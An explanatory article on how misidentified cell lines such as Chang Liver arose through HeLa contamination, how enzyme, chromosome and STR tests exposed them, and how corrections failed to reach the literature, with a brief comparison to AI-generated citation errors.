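# Misidentified cell lines and the correction of shared knowledge records: lessons for AI-generated errors

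## How a cell line acquires a false identity, and how the error reaches the record

A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories grow from one donor's tissue and share under a name. A cell line is misidentified, or false, if its cells do not come from the donor, tissue or species its name implies. Biologists have known since the 1960s that many commonly used lines are false, and papers based on those lines still appear.

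Chang Liver is a well-documented case. R. Shihman Chang, a pioneer of cell culture, wanted cells in which viruses would grow, and began the line in the early 1950s from a biopsy of a patient undergoing exploratory abdominal surgery. Nobody recorded the donor's sex, race, age or diagnosis. In a letter quoted in Hall's *The Notorious Chang Liver*, Chang later explained that growing viruses did not require this information. In December 1962 the line entered the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), which keeps cell lines and sells them to laboratories, as normal liver. The cells are HeLa cells, which descend from a cervical cancer. Hall searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2000 to 2016 and found 352 that used Chang Liver as a model of the liver and one whose abstract identified the cells as HeLa.

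It is clearer that HeLa got into the line than how it did. Hall points out that Chang was publishing work on HeLa in the 1950s, so the cells were in the laboratory. But the three papers Hall cites date from 1957 and 1958, some years after the biopsy, and they fit a mix-up at any time before the 1962 deposit about as well as one when the line was founded.

### HeLa, and the demand for cells that keep growing

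Ordinary cells from the body divide only a limited number of times in a dish, but the cells of a continuous line keep dividing as long as someone feeds them. Creative Nonfiction's *The Death and Life of Cell Culture* identifies the attraction of this for an experimenter, who can kill a whole batch and go back to the growing stock for more. Laboratories in different countries can also work on what they take to be the same material.

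HeLa was the first human line of this kind. Leftover tissue from a biopsy of Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore went to George Gey's tissue culture laboratory, where the cells grew rapidly (*Henrietta Lacks, HeLa cells, and cell culture contamination*, 2009). Nobody obtained her informed consent. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (Weiskirchen, 2026) dates the sample to 8 February 1951 and gives her age as 31. She was 30 if the birth date of 1 August 1920 in *Henrietta Lacks and America’s dark history of research involving African Americans* is right. She was 31 when she died that October.

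According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Honoring Henrietta*, the hospital gave the cells out freely and widely and never sold them. Weiskirchen writes that in the early years people often carried stocks between laboratories in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper, with no standard names and no quarantine on arrival. Then polio vaccine research created a need for HeLa in bulk, and the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama set up a production line. A Rotary document, *Selection of Tuskegee University as a cell culture factory site*, reports that the institute had shipped about 600,000 cultures by June 1955. This is not an ideal source for an exact figure, but HeLa certainly spread widely. NIH's *Impact of HeLa Cells on Biomedical Research* counts over 110,000 publications between 1953 and 2018 that cited its use.

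Many laboratories trying to start their own cell lines in the 1950s probably already had HeLa in the room. They also worked without laminar-flow cabinets, which now protect open flasks with a stream of filtered air.

### How one population replaces another

Cross-contamination, the entry of cells from one line into a culture of another, happens easily. *A Beginner's Guide to Cell Culture* mentions aerosols (fine droplets in the air), pipettes without plugs, and bottles of medium shared between several lines. HeLa cells can readily establish themselves in another line's culture because they divide unusually fast and, according to *Rapid detection of low‐level HeLa cell contamination in cell culture*, grow in many of the usual media.

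A short calculation shows what happens next. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that one HeLa cell lands among a million cells of a slower line. HeLa doubles about every 24 hours, the figure in *Addressing Ancestral Underrepresentation in Oncobiology*; let the slower line double every 48, and assume that both keep up a steady pace and neither harms the other. After $t$ days the ratio of HeLa cells to original cells is

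$$\frac{2^{t}}{10^{6} \times 2^{t/2}} = \frac{2^{t/2}}{10^{6}}$$

The two populations are equal after about 40 days, when $2^{t/2} = 10^{6}$. On day 20, HeLa is one cell in a thousand, and on day 30 it is about 3 percent of the flask. By day 50 it is 97 percent, and by day 60 the original cells are down to one in a thousand.

Routine care of the culture doesn't help. Every few days, as the flask fills up, a technician discards most of the cells and starts a new flask with the rest. This removes both populations in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. It can eliminate the HeLa cells only by chance, while they are few. If the technician keeps a quarter of the cells on day 4, when there are 16 HeLa cells, the chance of discarding all 16 is $0.75^{16}$, or about 1 percent.

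The 40 days depend on the difference between the growth rates. HeLa would need about 60 days against a line that doubles every 36 hours, and its share of the culture would not increase if the other line grew just as fast. If the pipette transfers a thousand HeLa cells instead of one, the 40 days fall to 20.

Complete replacements seem to be much more common than partial ones. *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) reports on 216 false lines found in manuscripts under consideration at the *International Journal of Cancer*. In 186 of them the contaminant had taken over completely, 16 were mixtures, and 14 were unintended hybrids. The count of mixtures may be too low. The usual test produces an STR profile, a list of the lengths of short repeated DNA sequences at set places in the genome, which identifies the donor. Weiskirchen notes that such methods have difficulty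 detecting a contributor that makes up less than 10 percent of the sample. In the example above, HeLa would stay below that level for the first 33 days, and anyone who froze vials in that time would be storing the contaminant along with the line.

If someone writes the wrong name on a vial or picks up the neighbouring flask, one cell line is immediately substituted for another, even if the new line grows more slowly. The *Terms of Reference* (2022) of the International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), a volunteer group of scientists, treat the outcome as much the same as contamination by a faster-growing line, since in both cases a culture goes by one name but corresponds to another line.

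Contamination does the most lasting damage when it happens while someone is still founding the line. The founder may have waited a long time for a sample to grow, so if a stray cell gets in and the flask suddenly fills, it looks like success, and there is no earlier stock to compare it with. *Cross-contamination of human cell lines* (Thornley, Veale and colleagues, 1988) describes early contamination in the Hcu lines, which supposedly came from the oesophageal tumours of different South African patients. The surviving lines, apparently with a single exception, were all the same contaminant, which was not the usual HeLa and was already present in a culture frozen in 1979. Thornley and colleagues had seen a first clue in 1983, when two of the lines were found to have the internal skeleton of a glandular tumour, but two outside laboratories then gave incompatible opinions on the chromosomes.

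Timing decides whether anything is left to rescue. Authentic stock means surviving cells that do come from the original donor, and ICLAC's *Definitions* explain why an early error leaves none, while after a late one, once the line is in several places, some laboratories may still hold the real thing. The way to find out is authentication, which means testing whether a culture matches the donor or a reference sample. (ICLAC uses "misidentified" only for the wrong donor or species. If the donor is right and the tissue or disease is wrong, its word is "misclassified".)

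Of the 608 lines in the February 2026 version of ICLAC's *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines*, 560 have no known authentic stock, and HeLa is the contaminant in 145 entries. The register lists cell lines rather than individual flasks, and a mix-up that affects only one laboratory's freezer may never be added, so it is weak evidence that nine in ten errors happen early.

Such local errors are common. The German cell bank DSMZ examined 848 leukaemia and lymphoma lines that it had received between 1990 and 2014. Souren and colleagues report that the rate of cross-contamination fell from 15 to 6 percent over that period among lines from their founders or certified banks, but stayed at 14 to 18 percent among lines obtained second-hand. A careful recipient is just as exposed, because the cells are already misidentified when they arrive. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification*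 reports that six salivary-gland cancer lines were all false: three were HeLa, one was a bladder cancer, and two were not human. The laboratory that tested them had never grown them at the same time as HeLa, and had never grown the bladder cancer line or any rat or mouse cells.

### From the flask to the literature

*The ghosts of HeLa* (Horbach and Halffman, 2017) traces how the error passes from the cells into print. One of its cases, the prostate cancer line ALVA-31, shows each step. A new line sometimes gets an establishing paper describing its origin; ALVA-31 dates from 1993. The founders then pass the cells on, directly or through a bank, and the recipients publish experiments on them. If the line is false, those papers are the primary contaminated literature. At some point somebody tests the cells and publishes a notifying paper. For ALVA-31 this happened in 2001, when researchers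 showed that it was identical to another prostate cancer line, PC-3. ICLAC can then add the line to its register, though neither the committee nor the register existed in 2001. Meanwhile, other authors cite the primary papers, and their work forms the secondary contaminated literature.

Horbach and Halffman counted 32,755 primary papers across all the misidentified lines they searched for. They found 56 that referred to ALVA-31 and 2,615 that cited those 56. Twenty-two of the 56 were published after the misidentification was discovered. Twenty of these used the cells, only two mentioned the misidentification, and the most recent work with the line appeared in 2016. One team repeated its work on PC-3 to rule out that a result was peculiar to ALVA-31, but the check could not do so because ALVA-31 cells are PC-3 cells. The error arguably did little harm otherwise, since one prostate cancer had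 stood in for another.

*A Specific Common Chromosomal Pathway for the Origin of Human Malignancy—II* (Minkler, Gofman and Tandy, 1970) has the same fault on a larger scale. Minkler and colleagues measured the chromosomes of 17 human cell lines, with labels ranging from bone marrow to heart and oesophagus. Chang Liver was among them, this time labelled embryonic liver. All 17 had an excess of one class of chromosome, E16, which the researchers took as strong support for the idea that a specific chromosomal imbalance underlies human cancer. But one of the lines was HeLa itself, and at least 14 of the other 16 now count as HeLa, so the 17 lines had at most three independent origins. Most of the 14 are listed as HeLa in ICLAC's *Database of Cross-Contaminated or Misidentified Cell Lines* (2016). RPMI-2650, which is not one of the 14, had by far the smallest excess, with 2.8 E16 chromosomes per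 cell, compared with 2.1 in normal cells and 8.2 in HeLa.

Minkler and colleagues knew that Stanley Gartler of the University of Washington had already published enzyme evidence that several such lines were HeLa. They replied that, if so, the lines had since come to differ in their other chromosomes but had kept this one excess, which suggested that immortal cells needed it. The argument had some merit, and ten of their 11 fresh tumours also showed a raised count, though a smaller one on average. But descendants of a single tumour may share a feature because the tumour had it, and without knowing which lines came from the same tumour, they could not tell the two explanations apart.

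Not every paper that used a misidentified cell line is wrong. Horbach and Halffman grant that some experiments can use any human cell, and growing viruses, Chang's original purpose, may well be one of them. They also grant that citing a paper does not always mean relying on it. But each reader has to learn that the line was misidentified and then work out the consequences for themselves.

### Cells, catalogue and papers

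The cells in the freezer, the catalogue entry and the published papers all need correcting, and someone different is responsible for each. For Chang Liver, the catalogue entries have been corrected best. In *reclassified cell lines* (2015), ATCC lists it among nine HeLa derivatives and strongly advises against using any of them as models of their supposed tissue. CellBank Australia's *Chang Liver (HeLa derivative)* keeps the old name but gives the tissue as cervix. In Cellosaurus, a public database of cell lines, the entry *Chang Liver* carries a "problematic" warning and describes the donor as female, aged 30 years and 6 months, which was Henrietta Lacks's age in February 1951.

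No authentic stock exists to replace the cells, so a laboratory can only discard or rename them, and nobody can recall every vial that was shared informally. Cellosaurus lists the line as discontinued at two cell banks. ATCC was still selling it, with a warning, when Hall wrote.

Most of the papers remain unchanged. A journal can correct or retract an article, or publish an expression of concern, a notice that a paper may be unreliable, but Horbach and Halffman observe that journals rarely use corrections or retractions for cell-line problems. The Cellosaurus entry carries a warning, but its reference list includes a 2008 paper whose title still describes Chang liver as a "normal hepatocyte cell line".

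Many people and machines consult and copy from papers, citation indexes, databases and encyclopaedias, which together form a shared knowledge infrastructure. An error in one of these records spreads to others, and correcting the source does not correct the copies. AI-generated errors enter the same records. A language model can produce an invented reference (a citation to a work that does not exist, also known as a hallucinated citation) or a false statement in an encyclopaedia article, which people and other models can then repeat. As with false cell lines for some sixty years, the problem is how to get a correction to everyone who holds a copy. A DNA test can expose a false culture, and a search for the cited work will often expose an invented reference, but there is no comparable test for a plausible false statement, so somebody has to check the evidence for it.

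## 1966 to 1981: enzyme and chromosome tests expose HeLa contamination

In the early 1960s, a cell bank could establish that a culture was human, but only rarely which human it came from. *The Animal Cell Culture Collection* (Stulberg, Coriell and colleagues, 1970) describes the checks that ATCC and its partner laboratories made before they certified a line. They mixed the cells with antisera that react with only one species, examined the chromosomes, and tried to infect the cells with poliovirus to help determine whether they came from a primate. These checks could not distinguish one person's cells from another's unless a donor had an unusual chromosome or an inherited biochemical defect.

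The checks did catch cells of the wrong species. *A Review of Cell Culture Contaminations* (Fogh, Holmgren and Ludovici, 1971) mentions a "guinea pig spleen" line that had already gone from Fort Detrick, a US Army site, to several other laboratories when tests showed that it was mouse. But the checks could not detect HeLa cells in a flask labelled human liver, because both are human.

Fogh and colleagues write that many investigators had long suspected mix-ups between human cell lines, with some reason. In the Society for In Vitro Biology's *Walter Nelson-Rees wins Lifetime Achievement Award*, John Masters recalls that soon after George Gey began handing out HeLa, many laboratories suddenly seemed able to keep human cells growing indefinitely, even cells from normal tissue, which almost never do this.

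### Gartler's two enzymes

Stanley Gartler, the University of Washington geneticist whose results Minkler and colleagues later tried to explain away, was looking for inherited markers to use in genetic experiments on human cells, not for contamination. In 1965 he collected 18 cell lines he thought were unrelated, according to the University of Washington's *Faculty spotlight* (2018).

His markers were isoenzymes, variant forms of an enzyme that do the same job but move through a gel at different speeds under an electric current. A technician bursts the cells, puts the extract into a slab of starch gel, runs a current through it, and then covers the gel with chemicals that change colour where the enzyme is working. The position of the coloured band shows which form the cells make. Testing about 20 samples takes a day or two.

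Gartler's two enzymes were glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase (G6PD), which has a fast form (type A) and a slower form (type B), and phosphoglucomutase (PGM). Fogh and colleagues report that, as understood at the time, about 30 percent of Black Americans and no white Americans had type A G6PD, while about 65 percent of both groups had PGM type 1. Every line that Gartler tested had type A G6PD and PGM type 1.

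Gartler then needed to know the HeLa donor's race. He wrote to Gey that he had searched the early papers on HeLa and found nothing about it, according to the letter quoted in Rebecca Skloot's *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks* (2010). Gey replied that the donor was "a colored woman". Gartler knew that at least some of the other donors were white and concluded that the simplest explanation was that all the lines were HeLa.

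Later accounts differ on how many cell lines Gartler tested, partly because he published two totals. Fogh and colleagues count 18 in his 1966 conference paper, including HeLa, and the remarks Skloot quotes from the meeting also include HeLa in the 18. The survey had grown to 20 lines by the time he published *Apparent HeLa Cell Contamination of Human Heteroploid Cell Lines* (1968). ("Heteroploid" cells have an abnormal number of chromosomes.) Writers often say that he found HeLa in 18 other lines, but the 1966 total included only 17 others.

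How surprising was it that all 18 matched? Suppose, against the evidence, that every donor had been a Black American, with a 30 percent chance of type A. The chance that 18 independent lines would all have it is

$$0.3^{18} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 4 in 10 billion. This slightly overstates the case. HeLa was the line that Gartler was comparing the others with, so only the other 17 need explaining, and $0.3^{17}$ is about 1.3 in a billion. If they must all have PGM type 1 as well, and people inherit the two enzymes independently, the chance falls to about one in a trillion. The supposition was generous in any case, since for a white donor the expected frequency of type A was zero.

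A number this small rules out coincidence, but all 18 lines could also match without contamination if long growth in a dish somehow turned every cell's G6PD into type A. The calculation also does not identify HeLa as the source. Gartler relied on HeLa's history for that, since it was the oldest of these lines, it had been widely distributed, and its donor was Black.

### Objections and retests

Gartler presented the results at a conference held in Bedford, Pennsylvania, on 11–15 September 1966 (Westfall, ed., *Second decennial review conference on cell tissue and organ culture*, 1967). Skloot puts the attendance at more than seven hundred people. Few of them had heard of Gartler, who was not a cell culturist.

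His second argument was about timing. When laboratories began to take precautions against mixing species, such as working under sterile hoods, reports of new human lines almost stopped. So did reports of spontaneous transformation, in which normal cells in a dish start to behave like cancer cells. This is what one would expect if the earlier "transformations" had really been HeLa cells taking over the cultures.

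The audience asked reasonable questions. Skloot describes a scientist asking how long Gartler had kept the cultures in his own laboratory, implying that he might have contaminated them himself. Gartler answered that he had analysed them before growing them there. He was also asked whether the cultures had arrived frozen, since cells might have mixed during thawing, and he said that the test did not require thawing them. Someone else asked whether transformation made all cells alike.

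Leonard Hayflick had started WISH, one of the lines Gartler suspected of contamination, with cells from his unborn daughter's amniotic sac. He asked whether anyone had found type A in white people, and Gartler said nobody had reported it. Hayflick later told the meeting that he had telephoned his wife to ask whether he was really the father, and that she had reassured him. Everyone laughed, and Skloot reports no further public comment on Gartler's findings at the conference.

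A retest by ATCC gave fairly good evidence against the suspicion about Gartler's laboratory. Montes de Oca, Macy and Shannon (1969), in *Isoenzyme Characterization of Animal Cell Cultures*, tested 34 human lines, mostly straight from freshly thawed ampoules, so another line had little opportunity to contaminate them after thawing. Twenty-four were type A and ten were type B. ATCC had already verified the species of all 34.

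In an overlapping study, Stulberg and colleagues compared results from ATCC and two other laboratories, each using a different type of gel. They found 24 type A lines and nine type B, and listed each donor's recorded race. Thirteen of the type A entries had white donors, and eight more, including Chang Liver, had no recorded race. Even with offshoots grouped with their parent lines, seven separate lines from white donors had an enzyme that nobody had ever found in a white person. Stulberg and a colleague had deposited two of the type A lines, Detroit-6 and Detroit-98, at ATCC, and Fogh had deposited a third, FL, so neither Stulberg nor Fogh had an interest in confirming the result. Stulberg and colleagues wrote that Gartler had "performed a great service".

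The idea that all cells converge in culture was harder to dismiss. Fogh and colleagues report that both enzymes stayed the same after cultures were infected with mycoplasmas (very small bacteria) or the tumour virus SV40, or exposed to X-rays. In a hundred fresh tumour cultures, the enzymes were consistent with the donor's race. This is good evidence that ordinary mishaps do not change a cell's enzyme type. But the objection was about cells that had been dividing for ten years or more, and fresh tumour cells had not had time to converge.

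A few older lines were more informative. RPMI-2650 was still type B after Montes de Oca and colleagues had transferred it to new flasks more than a hundred times. Stulberg and colleagues also mention a heteroploid line with type B, so an abnormal chromosome number does not always come with type A.

The MA160 line was puzzling because it was type A, like HeLa, but came from the prostate of a white man and still seemed to have a Y chromosome. HeLa has no Y because it came from a woman. In 1971, Fogh and colleagues considered three explanations: HeLa had contaminated the line after its cells transformed, the donor had Black ancestry, or type A eventually appears in all cells kept long enough. They left the question open.

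They also saw a limit to what Gartler's finding meant for cancer research. Finding HeLa in a supposedly transformed culture removes the evidence that a transformation took place, but it does not prove that none did, since HeLa could have arrived afterwards. Gartler was blunter, telling the conference that where a paper depended on the cells coming from a particular tissue, such as liver or bone marrow, he thought the work "would be best discarded".

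### Chromosomes as a second witness

Robert Stevenson, a member of the committee behind the ATCC collection, took Gartler seriously. According to Skloot, he met several leading cell culturists for lunch at the conference and told them to go home and test their lines. Many of the lines were type A, including skin cells that one researcher had transplanted onto a soldier's arm years earlier. That researcher had no HeLa in the laboratory, so the cells must have been contaminated before they arrived. Gartler spent "a fair amount of time" after the meeting checking other people's cultures. But Skloot writes that most researchers went on using the lines he had named.

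Few new reports of cross-contamination were appearing in 1971, probably because few people were testing for it. Fogh and colleagues suggested that year that greater awareness had perhaps made it rarer. *Identification of cells in culture* (Stulberg, Peterson and Simpson, 1976) reported tests of 246 cultures that laboratories had submitted. Of these, 14 percent contained cells of another species, and 25 percent of the human lines were HeLa. Nearly 30 percent of all the cultures had the wrong label. Laboratories may have been readier to submit cultures they already doubted, so the rate among all cultures in use could have been lower.

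The most persistent tester was Walter Nelson-Rees, a geneticist who co-directed a cell culture laboratory in Oakland for the University of California. The National Cancer Institute paid the laboratory to characterise, store and distribute cell lines, so it routinely received suspect cultures. His main tool was a new way of staining chromosomes. Trypsin, an enzyme that digests protein, prepares the chromosomes so that a dye called Giemsa gives each one a characteristic pattern of light and dark bands. Without the bands, a geneticist can identify a chromosome only roughly, by its size and shape. The bands also show which pieces of other chromosomes make up an abnormal one.

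HeLa has several of these rebuilt chromosomes, known as marker chromosomes, which normal human cells lack. They are much better evidence of HeLa contamination than an enzyme type, because nearly a third of Black donors would have type A, but two unrelated tumours are extremely unlikely to have broken and rejoined their chromosomes into the same set of markers.

Nelson-Rees combined the old evidence and the new in *HeLa cultures defined* (1976), published in *Science*. Whatever its label, a culture was to count as a strain of HeLa if it met four criteria:

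1. G6PD of the fast type A.
2. PGM type 1 at two separate genes, locus 1 and locus 3.
3. No Y chromosome under fluorescent staining.
4. The group of banded marker chromosomes present in known HeLa cells.

The first three tests are better at ruling out HeLa than at identifying it. Type B G6PD or a Y chromosome is strong evidence that a culture is not HeLa, but a line that matches HeLa on all three tests could still be genuine. Given the frequencies above, and assuming half of donors are women, about one in ten lines from Black donors would have type A G6PD, PGM type 1 at the first locus and no Y chromosome ($0.3 \times 0.65 \times 0.5 \approx 0.10$). The marker chromosomes identify HeLa positively, and they matter most for lines like Chang Liver, whose donor's race nobody had recorded.

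The shared chromosome rearrangements also made it very hard to defend convergence, the idea that unrelated cell lines had become alike in culture. Growth in culture could conceivably favour one form of an enzyme or an extra copy of a useful chromosome, but it is much less likely to cut and join chromosomes at the same places in cells from a liver, a larynx and an amniotic sac.

In *Genetic characteristics of the HeLa cell*, Hsu, Schacter and colleagues made a further check by working out Henrietta Lacks's genetic type from those of her husband, her children and HeLa itself. They deduced that she had inherited both forms of G6PD, although HeLa makes only type A. This fits earlier work by Gartler and the pathologist David Linder. The G6PD gene is on the X chromosome, and each of a woman's cells uses only one of her two X chromosomes, so a tumour that grows from a single cell makes only one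 form.

### The lists in *Science*

*Eradication of Cross-Contaminated Cell Lines* (Nardone, 2006) quotes Nelson-Rees as saying that he wrote 25 reports from 1970 to 1974, "none of which caused a stir". On 7 June 1974, *Science* published his results for 20 cultures, nine of which had both type A G6PD and HeLa's banded markers. Two of the nine, HBT-3 and HBT-39B, were supposed to be breast cancers, and laboratories were using them widely in breast cancer research. Barbara Culliton, a journalist at *Science*, wrote in the same issue that if Nelson-Rees was right, many people might have been wasting their time and money. Nelson-Rees later recalled that this list "caused quite a tremor".

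The 1976 paper added 11 lines that nobody had previously reported as contaminated, and cited all the known publications on distinguishing HeLa from other cells. Another list followed in 1977, and the longest in 1981. By then many of the errors did not involve HeLa. Lab Manager's *Pseudoscience is stripped of its mask* gives examples from the 1981 paper: a supposed human breast cancer line and a supposed chicken line were both rat, a supposed mongoose line was human, and a supposed hamster line was marmoset. Six cultures from Russia, supposedly of independent origin, were all HeLa.

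Masters credits Nelson-Rees with finding HeLa's marker chromosomes in over 40 lines and publishing 11 papers on the subject, five of them in *Science*. Nardone gives a larger total of 279 contaminated cultures from 45 laboratories, which is compatible with Masters's count because it includes other contaminants as well as HeLa.

### The 1977 survey

As the lists of misidentified lines grew, a survey in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* reported that most of the human tumour lines it covered were free of HeLa contamination. *Absence of HeLa cell contamination in 169 cell lines derived from human tumors* (1977) covered 192 lines, of which 169 were type B. Of the 23 type A lines, three came from Black donors. According to the abstract, there was "reasonable doubt" that all of the other 20 would turn out to be HeLa.

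The 169 lines that made type B are good evidence that most human tumour lines were not HeLa. HeLa does not make type B, so it had not replaced the original cells in these lines, which were 88 percent of the total. Researchers deciding whether to trust tumour lines at all needed to know this.

The survey does not contradict Gartler's result, though, and in one respect it supports it. Finding type B in other lines does not show that the 1950s lines he found to be type A were uncontaminated. Under the convergence theory, tumour lines should become type A in culture, but 169 had not, although a defender of the theory could argue that some had not been growing long enough. The 20 doubtful lines, about 10 percent of the sample, needed an explanation unless their donors had unrecorded Black ancestry. Contamination was the obvious one, and marker chromosomes could have confirmed or ruled it out in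 each case.

A type B result also does not rule out contamination by a line other than HeLa. If a line from one white donor replaced a line from another, the culture would be type B before and after. PGM typing would also miss the replacement if both donors had type 1, which at a frequency of 65 percent happens for about 42 percent of pairs ($0.65^2$). The survey's title is therefore accurate, but it does not mean that the 169 lines had their correct identities. The Hcu oesophageal lines, for instance, were misidentified although their contaminant was not HeLa.

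### What naming the lines achieved

Gartler's chart at Bedford listed each line with the person or place that supplied it, and the lists in *Science* continued to expose the work of well-known laboratories. This was in effect a method of correction in which the tester published the name of the false line and relied on its founder and users to make the remaining corrections.

Gertrude Buehring writes in the University of California's *Walter Anthony Nelson-Rees* (2010) that some founders told every laboratory to which they had sent the cells, as well as the journals that had published their work, so that the editors could print an alert. This was about as complete a correction as anyone could have made at the time, since no outsider had a founder's list of recipients. Neither Buehring nor Masters, who describes similar cases, says how many founders did this.

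Others doubted the results and carried on, and papers using several of the lines that Gartler exposed were still appearing decades later. Some of this was indifference rather than stubbornness. *Dr. Nelson-Rees on cell line contamination, 1994 memoir* (2021) includes part of an interview that Nelson-Rees gave to Stevenson in 1994. He put most of the blame for the original problem on virologists, who in his view "simply didn't give a damn" what cells they were growing as long as their viruses grew. He and Stevenson agreed that to such users a cell was "just a bag of enzymes". People with that attitude had little reason to act on a list of misidentified lines, and for some of their experiments the cells' identity may not have mattered. But they also passed the cells on to people who needed real liver cells.

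A third group was openly hostile. Buehring writes that opponents called Nelson-Rees's papers the "hit list", and Nelson-Rees reported an anonymous telegram offering him a one-way ticket to South Africa. An editorial in *Nature* called him a "self-appointed vigilante", a charge Weiskirchen dates to 1981. "Self-appointed" was only partly fair. The National Cancer Institute was funding his laboratory to characterise cell lines, but nobody had given him the job of announcing other people's errors, and no committee existed to hear a cell line's founder before a list was published.

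In 1981 Nelson-Rees and six co-authors reported in *Nature* that four cultures supposedly taken from patients with Hodgkin's disease did not come from those patients and were not HeLa either. Three were identical human cells of unknown origin, and the fourth matched an owl monkey line that the contributor's laboratory also kept. Nardone quotes a Washington reporter who responded with words such as "forgery" and "fraud". After that, the founder of a cell line probably had more reason to keep quiet about an honest mix-up.

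Public naming does not seem to have been a mistake. The same laboratory produced the same kind of evidence for the 25 reports that went unnoticed and for the 1974 list, but people paid attention to the list, which appeared prominently and named lines on which a major research programme depended. This is only one comparison, and the importance of the breast cancer lines may have mattered more than the prominence of the journal. Still, the quieter approach had been tried for four years and had little effect.

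But attention did not reliably lead to correction. Nardone thinks people wrongly assumed that disclosure would be enough to make researchers change what they did. Researchers did not have to change, because no journal or funder yet asked for a test. The most important step was left to the founder of a cell line, who had the most to lose by taking it. Writing to every recipient and journal meant admitting to years of wasted work, while a founder who ignored the list could go on publishing. In 2012, WSU News reported Gartler telling an audience that "people don't like to be told they're wrong" and that some scientists had still not forgiven him.

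### The end of Nelson-Rees's work

Nelson-Rees retired soon after the longest of his lists, in 1981 according to Buehring's tribute and in 1980 according to Masters's. He was 52 at most, and Masters regrets that he left at the height of his renown. Neither tribute gives a reason. Buehring, an admirer, describes the hostility toward him in detail but does not connect it with his leaving, and neither mentions a loss of funding, though his laboratory depended on money from the National Cancer Institute. Nelson-Rees went on to write about California artists and to deal in their paintings with his partner, James Coran. The journalist Michael Gold recounted his campaign in *A Conspiracy of Cells* (1986).

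Masters believes standards slipped afterwards, perhaps because Nelson-Rees was no longer there to enforce them, or because a new generation of researchers did not know about the problem. Both explanations are plausible, because the lists had depended heavily on one laboratory continuing to test what others sent it. DNA fingerprinting, which arrived in the 1980s, confirmed Nelson-Rees's results.

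## 1981 to 2025: DNA profiling and the disputes over exposed cell lines

Nelson-Rees's marker chromosomes identified HeLa well, but a laboratory that suspected some other mix-up had no equally good test. It needed one that could distinguish cells from any two donors and give results that another laboratory could check without requesting the cells.

DNA fingerprinting met the first need. An enzyme cuts the DNA into fragments, an electric current sorts them by length, and probes for repeated sequences reveal a pattern of bands that differs from person to person. In 1990 Dennis Gilbert's team used this method to compare 46 human lines with one another, 1,035 pairs in all, according to AZoLifeSciences' *What is Cell Culture Forensics*. But images of bands from different gels are hard to align, so the method was better for comparing cultures within one laboratory than for building a shared catalogue.

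### How STR profiling works

STR profiling replaced the picture with a list of numbers. At many places in the human genome, called markers, a sequence of four or five DNA letters repeats several times in a row, and the number of repeats varies between people. Everyone has two copies of each marker, one from each parent. Someone who inherited 10 repeats from one parent and 12 from the other has the variants (alleles) "10, 12" at that marker, while someone who inherited 12 from both has just "12".

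Phuchareon, Ohta and colleagues (2009) used a typical version of the test in *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 6 Adenoid Cystic Carcinoma Cell Lines*. Short pieces of DNA called primers attach on either side of each repeat region, and a copying reaction (PCR) multiplies the DNA between them. A fluorescent dye makes the copies visible, an instrument separates them by length, and software converts each length into a number of repeats. Their kit covered eight STR markers and amelogenin, a gene that indicates sex because it differs between the X and Y chromosomes. The chance that two unrelated people match at all nine is less than one in ten billion.

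In 2001 John Masters and colleagues proposed the STR profile as an international reference standard for human cell lines. *Human Rhabdomyosarcoma Cell Lines for Rhabdomyosarcoma Research* lists the method's strengths as a simple code, reproducible results and low cost. Almeida, Cole and Plant (2016) point out in *Standards for Cell Line Authentication and Beyond* that STR profiling is also the only method with a comprehensive written standard.

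Two cultures of the same line often differ a little. Cancer cells lose and rearrange chromosomes, and a subgroup with a slightly different profile can take over a flask, which happened to two of four leukaemia lines in one experiment that the rhabdomyosarcoma review describes. A laboratory therefore needs a way to score a partial match. The Tanabe formula treats the two profiles alike:

$$\text{Tanabe} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared alleles}}{\text{alleles in sample} + \text{alleles in reference}}$$

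The Masters formula divides by one profile only, and the user chooses which:

$$\text{Masters} = \frac{\text{shared alleles}}{\text{alleles in reference (or in sample)}}$$

By convention, a score of 80 percent or more suggests a common donor. *KUSp, a novel oral spindle cell squamous cell carcinoma cell line* applies this threshold to a new mouth cancer line.

One of the salivary-gland lines, ACCS, shows how lost DNA affects the scores. Its cells are really T24, a bladder cancer line. Counting amelogenin, ACCS has ten alleles, and T24 has the same ten plus three more. The Tanabe score is $20/23$, or 87 percent. The Masters score is 100 percent if the denominator is the allele count of the sample, ACCS, but 77 percent ($10/13$) if it is that of the reference, T24. The founders of ACCS had apparently been growing a copy of T24 that had lost three alleles.

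### A contaminated sample that passed

In a mixed culture, the sample has extra alleles instead of missing ones. *Cell line authentication: a commercial service provider perspective* (Ralston and Haskayne, 2026) describes a case from the British testing company NorthGene. A customer sent in cells labelled CHP-212, a neuroblastoma line. The company compared them with the line's published profile at 16 markers, leaving out amelogenin and one marker that had failed. Five of the 16 are shown below, alongside the profile of the contaminant the company later identified, the lung cancer line NCI-H1299.

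| Marker | Customer's sample | CHP-212 | NCI-H1299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D5S818 | 10, 11, 12 | 10, 12 | 11 |
| D7S820 | 10, 11 | 11 | 10 |
| D21S11 | 27, 29, 32.2 | 27, 29 | 32.2 |
| D2S1338 | 22, 23, 24, 25 | 22, 25 | 23, 24 |
| TPOX | 8, 11 | 8, 11 | 8 |
| Alleles at all 16 markers | 38 | 27 | 21 |

(An allele of 32.2 has 32 full repeats and two letters of another.)

All 27 of the CHP-212 alleles are in the sample, so the Tanabe score is

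$$\frac{2 \times 27}{38 + 27} = \frac{54}{65} \approx 83\%$$

which counts as "related". Masters against the reference is $27/27$, or 100 percent. On either score the culture passes, although a second cell line is growing in it.

The formulas are working as designed here. The Masters score against the reference measures only whether the expected alleles are present and ignores any extra ones. The Tanabe score falls with each foreign allele, but slowly. The sample had 11, and the score would have dropped below 80 percent only with 14.

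The raw profile was much more suspicious than the scores. One person's cells should have at most two alleles at a marker, but this sample had three or four at eight of the 16 markers. NorthGene repeated the DNA extraction and ruled out contamination by its own staff and by other samples in the run. Another possible cause was microsatellite instability, a defect in some tumours that changes the length of DNA repeats, but the published CHP-212 profile showed no sign of it.

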